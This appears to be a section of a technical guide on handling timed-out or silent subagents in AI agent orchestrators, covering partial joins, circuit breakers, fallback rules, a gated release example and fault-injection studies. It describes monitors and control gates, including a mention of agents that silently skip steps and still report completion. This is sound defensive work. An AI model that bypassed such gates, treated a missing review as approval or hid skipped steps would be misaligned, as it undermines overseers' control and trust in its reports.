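The code records separately whether a timed-out subagent has stopped, because changing its label doesn't stop it. *AnovaX* (2026) describes a voice assistant with up to eight subagents at a time. The assistant's monitor checks for overdue subagents every half-second and moves them to the state "KILLED". A developer who uses a label like that should make sure the process has ended.

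Having the harness assign these labels is safer than relying on the model to notice a problem. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), Kraishan tested six models in 1,920 trials, most with one deliberate tool fault. The agents treated the tool's reply as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials where it was an explicit error, but in only 58.8 percent where it was a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials with no fault. Instructing them to check each result did not improve detection.

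### When fewer results are enough

Some joins can continue before every subagent has returned. If an orchestrator starts N subagents and can do without m of them, and each hangs independently with probability p, the chance that the join blocks is:

1 − Σ C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N − k), summed from k = 0 to m

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k subagents from N. The table assumes 20 subagents that each hang 1 percent of the time. Its middle column repeats the earlier example in which hangs occur on only one day in ten, when each subagent has a 10 percent chance of hanging.

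| Results needed | Independent hangs | Hangs concentrated on one day in ten | All 20 hang together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 of 20 | 18.2% | 8.8% | 1% |
| 19 of 20 | 1.7% | 6.1% | 1% |
| 18 of 20 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 1% |

Accepting 18 results nearly eliminates blocking if the hangs are independent. It helps much less when the hangs share a cause, and not at all when every subagent hangs at once.

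It also shortens the wait for slow subagents. If healthy subagents take as long as the security reviews in the earlier example, all 20 finish within 20 minutes in 33 percent of jobs, but at least 18 do so in 91 percent.

The orchestrator should accept fewer results only if they are interchangeable. When 20 subagents estimate the same delivery time, 18 estimates are nearly as good as 20. But if 20 security reviewers each read different files and only 18 report back, a tenth of the files go unreviewed, and probably the most difficult ones.

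When subagents vote, the orchestrator can stop waiting once the remaining votes can't change the outcome. If 18 of 20 subagents have voted 14 to 4, it can stop, but if they have voted 10 to 8, the missing two could still produce a tie. When a single objection is enough to block an action, the orchestrator has to wait for everyone, because an attacker could otherwise delay the two reviewers most likely to object.

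### Circuit breakers and separate pools

A circuit breaker limits how long an orchestrator keeps sending work to a service that has stopped responding. Normally the breaker is closed and requests go through. After a set number of failures it opens, and every new request fails immediately. After a pause, it lets a trial request through. The breaker closes if the trial succeeds and otherwise stays open for another pause.

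Suppose the model provider stops responding just as an orchestrator starts working through 20 tasks, six at a time, with a 10-minute timeout for each. Without a circuit breaker, the tasks time out in four groups, which takes 40 minutes. If a breaker opens after five timeouts in a row, it opens when the first group times out at 10 minutes. The other 14 tasks then fail immediately, so the orchestrator can report the outage half an hour sooner.

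The threshold has to allow for tasks that are healthy but slow. In the earlier example, a 10-minute limit stops 18 percent of healthy reviews, so a breaker that opened after one timeout would often open because of a healthy review. If run times are independent, five healthy reviews in a row would all time out only about once in 5,000 tries.

A breaker in front of a gate must never treat an unavailable reviewer as an approval. While the breaker is open, the harness should label each review as failed, and the action should stay on hold.

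Bernstein responds more gradually, lowering the limit on how many agents may run at once by one when more than 20 percent of recent tasks have failed. It raises the limit again after the error rate has stayed below 5 percent for about two minutes. High error rates never lower the limit below one, so some work can always run to show whether the fault has cleared. A hung task affects the error rate only after its deadline passes. Bernstein can also stop a whole run when it reaches a spending limit, if the user has set one, which helps with subagents that stay busy without finishing.

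Separate resource pools keep one kind of work from using up all the capacity. An orchestrator with six slots could reserve two for security reviews and other gates. If four subagents writing release notes hang, they fill their own pool, but the reviewers can still run. The developer can divide database connections and the model budget in the same way.

The drawback is that the two reserved slots stay empty when there is nothing to review. Separate slots also don't help if both pools depend on the same model provider and it goes down. A company that wants its reviews to continue during an outage would need a second provider, and would have to check that the second model is a good enough reviewer.

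### Two proposed sets of fallback rules

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) and *The Agent Operating System* both propose general rules for handling agents when something goes wrong. In *AGENTSAFE*, a monitor watches for unsafe or unusual behaviour. If it finds any, it can restrict the agent to reading or searching, and it quarantines the tools, data and outputs involved. For more serious problems, it can pause the agent, cut it off from sensitive resources or shut it down permanently. In one example, a hospital agent that tries to open the records of patients it has no reason to see loses the ability to make new queries, but can still summarize the charts it is allowed to use.

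This protects against an agent that does too much, but a hung subagent may do nothing, so the monitor would have to count silence as unusual behaviour. Restricting a silent reviewer to read-only work wouldn't produce a review, though restricting the orchestrator waiting for it could be useful.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) does not allow agents to bypass the service that enforces a company's rules just because that service is unreachable. The possible responses are to proceed, proceed with a warning, retry, use a fallback, escalate to a person, or terminate the work. The company's policy determines how far a service may degrade. A customer-support agent might give a limited answer, while a safety-critical controller might halt. The system must also record that it is running in a reduced mode, so that nobody mistakes this for normal operation.

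Sharma and Shah distinguish work that met its success criteria, work that was deliberately stopped under the rules, and work that failed. These three categories are less detailed than the six labels above, but they still separate a refusal from a fault.

Neither proposal comes with test results, so there is no evidence yet about how well either system would apply its rules. Khan and colleagues plan to run 50 to 100 test scenarios, and Sharma and Shah propose fault-injection tests. The rule against bypassing an unreachable check is still sound because it follows from the principle of fail-safe defaults.

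### The release example

In the release example, the next action is publishing, which is hard to undo, but the release notes are optional. If the subagent writing them times out, the orchestrator can retry once and, if that fails, publish with a plain list of changes and a line such as "Full release notes will follow".

The release requires a security review, so disclosing that the review is missing isn't enough. Suppose the tests pass and the notes arrive, but the reviewer times out. The orchestrator should stop the reviewer, start a replacement if there is time, and keep the release on hold. Meanwhile, it can build the version and test it on a private server. If the replacement also times out, the orchestrator asks a security engineer to review the code by a set time. If the engineer doesn't reply, the orchestrator holds the release that day and reports that the review timed out twice.

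A partial review saves work, even though it doesn't open the gate. If the reviewer has covered half of the changed files, its replacement can start with the other half, as long as the code hasn't changed since.

The company may let a senior engineer waive the review in an emergency. The orchestrator should then record the engineer's name and "released without security review", because a waiver doesn't mean anyone has checked the code.

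### Testing with deliberate faults

Developers can test these rules by fault injection, causing failures on purpose and observing the response. A small program between the orchestrator and the subagent can delay or discard messages. The tests should use a copy of the publishing system that only records requests, so that a failed test can't publish anything to customers.

| Fault | How to cause it | What should happen |
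| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | Deliver one correct review just before the time limit and another just after it | The orchestrator accepts the early one and labels the other as timed out |
| Silence | Accept the task, keep the connection open and never reply | The review times out and the release stays on hold |
| Lost result | Let the reviewer finish, then discard its report | The orchestrator recovers a saved copy or starts a replacement |
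| Late result | Deliver the original report after the replacement has finished | The orchestrator logs it and flags any weakness that the replacement missed |
| Absent approver | Send the request to a test account that nobody reads | Other work finishes, and the orchestrator refuses the action at the deadline |

Developers should also trigger several faults at once, because some problems, like the one behind Amazon's 2001 outage, appear only when faults coincide. In a system with 20 reviewers, for example, a developer can stop all 20 from responding at the same time.

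### What fault-injection studies have found

Researchers have published many fault-injection studies of agents in 2026, but few test what happens when no response arrives. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) injects seven types of fault. Timeouts make up 30 percent of its faults, but each is an error message stating that the request timed out. Kraishan's timeouts work the same way. *OrchestraBench* injects failures by changing the prompt. These experiments can show how an agent responds to a detected failure, but not whether the orchestrator would have detected a hang.

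*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) did include tools that never respond. Its mix of faults is based on 57,240 discussions from public projects that provide tools through MCP. About 8 percent of the failures in those discussions were silent. That is higher than the share of hangs in the two bug studies described earlier, but it concerns tools rather than harnesses.

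They then ran 25 tasks with two models and three agent frameworks, for a total of 1,350 runs with and without faults. With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The time limit was 50 minutes per task. Of 450 runs with faults, 30 did not finish: 20 with the larger model and 10 with the smaller one. The difference could be chance, but there was no sign that the larger model handled faults better. The published scores combine all types of fault, so they don't show the effect of silence alone.

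The largest study of messages between agents is *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It tested three models and three ways of connecting a small group of agents on 100 tasks. The researchers dropped, delayed, shortened or corrupted messages, or replaced them with old ones. They applied 15,882 faults, and 80.2 percent of the affected runs failed.

Shortened messages were the hardest to notice. In 76.2 percent of the failures they caused, the agents carried on with no immediate sign of trouble. This never happened when the final handoff of evidence was lost or missed its deadline. A join should therefore check for partial results as carefully as for missing ones.

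The design with a second path for evidence succeeded in 53.0 percent of runs with faults, compared with about 3 percent for the other two designs. It had a built-in advantage when the researchers interfered with the final handoff, because the second path carried evidence copied before that point. When the fault came before the evidence was copied, the second path made almost no difference. Adding the second path recovered 19 to 27 percent of failures, while changing the model recovered at most 4.5 percent.

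Zhou and colleagues also tested two remedies on a smaller set of faults. Resending messages, with protection against duplicates, fixed 67.9 percent of the 106 failures. Checking the evidence and refetching it fixed the other 32.1 percent. Neither remedy fixed any failure that the other fixed, which supports choosing a response by the type of failure. All 18 runs of the single-path design recovered when corruption affected only the first handoff, but none recovered when it also affected the replacement messages.

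In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues delayed one message or model call by one second in ChatDev, a group of agents that writes software. They ran 30 tasks five times under each condition. Delaying a model call made the run 48.1 seconds longer on average, and delaying a message between agents made it 59.2 seconds longer. The median increases were only 13.9 and 6.6 seconds, so a few very long runs probably raised the averages. Some of the increase may also be ordinary variation, since ChatDev's run time varies even without a fault.

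Almost no one seems to have tested what happens when an approver is absent. Iannillo and colleagues left out systems that involve a person. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) injects faults into guardrails, the automatic checks on what an agent may do, but it measures whether a diagnostic tool can find the fault afterwards. A developer also needs to know whether the action went ahead.

### What to measure

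Four measures cover most of what a developer needs to know:

- **Time to detect** is the time from the injected fault to the moment the orchestrator records a timeout or failure. The longest time matters as well as the average.
- **Healthy runs killed** is the share of working subagents that the orchestrator stops. The developer can find it by testing slow subagents that would have finished.
- **Unreviewed actions** are actions that went ahead without the approval they needed. The developer should count them in the publishing system's own records, because the orchestrator may wrongly believe that it had approval.
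- **Orphans left** are processes and remote tasks that are still running a few minutes after the orchestrator gave up on them.

A developer can detect hangs sooner by shortening the time limit, but this kills more healthy runs. Unreviewed actions involve no such trade-off, and the target for them is zero.

Measuring only how quickly jobs finish can be misleading, because a run that skips steps would count as a fast recovery. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes runs in which several tools failed and the system continued to the end with some steps silently missing.

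Each test needs many runs, with and without the fault. In Kraishan's experiment, two runs of the same task without any fault ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. A developer who compared one faulty run with one normal run could easily blame the fault for a difference that also occurs between normal runs.

Passing every test only limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. If 300 independent tests produce no unreviewed actions, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 percent. Khan and colleagues give an example in which an agent must halt within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9 percent of the time. Supporting that claim with the same confidence would take about 3,000 independent tests without a failure.

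Developers should repeat the tests after every update, because a new version can change a default. Claude Code gained a 60-second limit on questions and lost it within two version numbers, and a test with an absent approver would have detected both changes.
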